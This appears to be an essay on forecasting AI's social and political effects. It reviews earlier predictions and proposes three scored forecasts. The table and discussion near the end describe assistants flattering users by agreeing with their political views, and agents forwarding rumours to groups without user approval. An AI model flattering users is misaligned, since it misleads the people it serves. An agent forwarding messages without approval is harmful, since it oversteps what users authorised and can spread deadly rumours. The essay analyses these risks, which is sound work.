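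AI agents could bring virality back. Without an agent, a rumour spreads only when someone reads it, believes it and presses a button, and WhatsApp's forwarding caps worked by slowing that last step. An agent told to keep the neighbourhood informed might forward every alarming message it receives. If each message reaches 20 people and 4 percent of them forward it by hand, the reproduction number is 0.8. If one recipient in ten also had an agent that always forwarded such messages, the share who forward would rise to 13.6 percent and the reproduction number to about 2.7. No such wave of rumours has happened, and a company could prevent one by requiring the user to approve each message.

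### Social media's five features, two years on

In March 2024 the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that AI shares five attributes through which social media had harmed society (Sanders and Schneier (2024), *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*). They did not think the attributes were inherently harmful, but they wanted governments to act before companies' incentives became entrenched.

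| Attribute | Their expectation | What has happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies will put ads in conversations, and users will struggle to tell a good answer from a paid one | ChatGPT carries ads, but OpenAI labels them and says they do not influence answers |
| Surveillance | Companies will target people using their past chats | OpenAI matches ads to current and past chats unless the user objects, but gives advertisers only totals |
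| Virality | AI will mass-produce falsehoods and fake accounts that spread on social media | Many AI-made political ads in 2026, but no sign of a large effect on voters |
| Lock-in | Users will not want to leave an assistant that knows them well | Assistants remember past chats and agents connect to personal accounts; users can download their ChatGPT history |
| Monopoly | A few firms will dominate and then exploit their users | Two assistants have over a billion users each, but they compete, and Gemini gained 350 million in a year |

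The forecast about advertising was the boldest, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was then calling ads a last resort. It came true within two years. The forecast about hidden ads has not come true as far as anyone knows, but outsiders would find it hard to detect a slight preference for an advertiser's products in ordinary answers.

Sanders and Schneier were less convincing about what follows from the five attributes. A feature can carry over to a new technology without its harms. Comparing the six platforms gives little reason to blame advertising by itself and cannot isolate the effects of lock-in or monopoly. Assistants also mostly lack the easy sharing that spread falsehoods. The five attributes leave out flattery, which may be the closest thing an assistant has to engagement ranking.

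In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed at which people and organizations change will determine how soon its effects arrive. They think societies have most neglected resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. On this view, a forecaster should spend less time on what an assistant can do and more on courts, newspapers, election offices and schools.

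The platforms give some support to each side. Local conditions probably mattered more than WhatsApp's design in determining where its rumours led to killings, and campaigns adopted AI-made ads later than many people expected. But the argument that AI will take effect slowly applies better to hospitals and companies than to persuasion. A business may need years to reorganize around AI, while a voter can ask ChatGPT about a candidate immediately. More than a billion people adopted assistants without waiting for institutions to do so. Institutions seem more likely to affect how much damage a bad answer does than how soon people hear it.

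### How people forecast AI's social effects now

The 2004 survey of internet experts asked respondents to accept or reject several claims at once, and it did not say how to check whether the claims came true. Elon University, which helped run it, later asked about each topic separately. For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), it asked roughly 300 experts how AI would affect each of 12 human capacities, such as empathy and deep thinking. Most expected more harm than good for nine of the 12. But this survey also did not say how to measure empathy in 2035, so the answers can never be marked right or wrong.

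Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) argue in *Artificial Canaries* that the questions in expert surveys are often ambiguous and that respondents have no training in making numerical forecasts. The results also don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, collects numerical forecasts about AI. Since 2025, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has put new questions to more than 300 experts about once a month and compared their answers with those of the public and of people with strong forecasting records. The median expert predicted that 15 percent of adults will use AI for companionship or emotional support every day in 2030. A survey that year could check this forecast, but it would measure only use, and heavy use of AI companions could have good, bad or no effects on politics.

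Question tournaments have the same strengths, and mistakes in their forecasts are easy to find. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people for long-range forecasts. Its experienced forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its subject experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Because the questions were precise, it was possible to measure how far off the forecasters were, which was not possible with the 2004 survey. Organizers also prefer questions with a clear answer, and a school mathematics contest is much easier to score than partisan hostility.

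Written scenarios explain mechanisms better. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes events month by month and sometimes gives numbers, such as 20 percent of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027. Gallup regularly asks that question, so readers can check the prediction. But each event depends on earlier ones, and if an early one does not happen, readers cannot tell how to score the later ones. The scenario has two endings, depending on whether the leading company slows down. This makes it a rough conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what will happen if a stated choice or event occurs first.

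Cremer and Whittlestone propose a way to connect such choices to warning signs. Experts list the milestones on the way to an event and draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that every route to the event passes through, is a "canary" that people should watch. They use voter manipulation as an example, and suggest that clumsy language was holding back fake accounts because people stopped replying once they noticed they were talking to a program.

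That obstacle is gone, and chatbots now change people's opinions in experiments. But there was little sign of this effect in the 2026 midterms, when few Americans asked chatbots about the election. The warning sign correctly indicated what chatbots would be able to do, but not how people would use them. A warning sign for political harm should therefore also track what companies allow chatbots to do and how people use them.

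### Three forecasts in place of one

The forecast "AI will polarize politics" has all the faults of the 2004 statements. Any bitter election could be taken to confirm it, and it doesn't identify anything a company could change. The three forecasts below replace it with predictions about partisan hostility, belief in falsehoods and violence. Their percentages are judgements, not calculations.

| | Flattery | Paid persuasion | Agents that forward messages |
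|---|---|---|---|
| Design trigger | By the end of 2027, an outside audit finds that an assistant with over 500 million weekly users agrees with the user's political opinion in at least 80 percent of test chats, whichever side the user is on | By July 2028, OpenAI or Google lets American campaigns sponsor an agent in its assistant | By the end of 2028, a widely used agent can forward messages to groups without approval in a country with recent killings over rumours |
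| Measure | In a field experiment of at least three months, users of the flattering version have a thermometer gap at least 2 points wider than users of a neutral one | Among people randomly chosen to see the agent, belief in a false claim it made is at least 5 percentage points higher than among people randomly kept from seeing it | At least ten deaths in a year that a court, official inquiry or published study links to rumours that agents forwarded |
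| Date | End of 2029 | End of 2029, for the 2028 election | End of 2030 |
| Early warning sign | Agreement rises from one update to the next, or a company gives users' ratings more weight in training | OpenAI allows ads beside political conversations or drops politics from its list of banned ads | Agents send one in 20 of the most forwarded messages that users donate to researchers |
| Chance of the trigger | 25 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent |
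| Chance of harm if it happens | 25 percent | 35 percent | 5 percent |

The flattery threshold of 2 points is within the range of known effects, since a week of extra hostile posts on X made people rate the other party 2.5 points colder. The chance of reaching it is only 25 percent because an assistant can agree with a user about taxes without attacking the user's opponents, and because slanted video recommendations barely changed opinions in the YouTube experiments.

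Paid persuasion has the highest conditional chance of harming politics. The most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments also made the most false claims, and sponsors would want persuasive chatbots. But users would know that a campaign was paying, and much of the effect on opinion faded within a month. For agents, the deaths in India show that fast-spreading rumours can lead to killings. But killings take much more than a message, and companies could slow forwarding as WhatsApp did.

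Multiplying the last two rows gives the chance that both the trigger and the harm happen, which is about 6 percent for flattery, 7 percent for paid persuasion and 1.5 percent for agents. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one of these harms would be about 14 percent. The table doesn't cover every route to harm, so the chance that AI does some political damage by 2030 must be higher than that.

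A conditional forecast can mislead if the trigger and the harm share a cause. For example, a company might allow political ads because the whole country had become less strict about campaign lies, in which case belief in falsehoods would rise even without the ads. The first two measures deal with this by comparing randomly assigned groups. The third measure cannot, because the experiment would be unethical, so its result would depend on careful investigation of each death.

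Someone also has to collect the evidence. Advertisers routinely withhold an ad from a random group of people to measure whether it works, so the company would already have most of the data for the second forecast. It would have to share them, however. Outside researchers could test flattery without permission by building their own chat interface, much as researchers built a copy of YouTube. If the trigger happens and nobody runs the test, the forecast is unresolved, and counting it as a false alarm would be a mistake.

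If the trigger never happens, the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong. This matters because a good warning can prevent what it warns about, as may have happened with YouTube's recommendations. If OpenAI keeps its ban on political ads through 2028, a calm election would not be evidence that paid persuasion is harmless.
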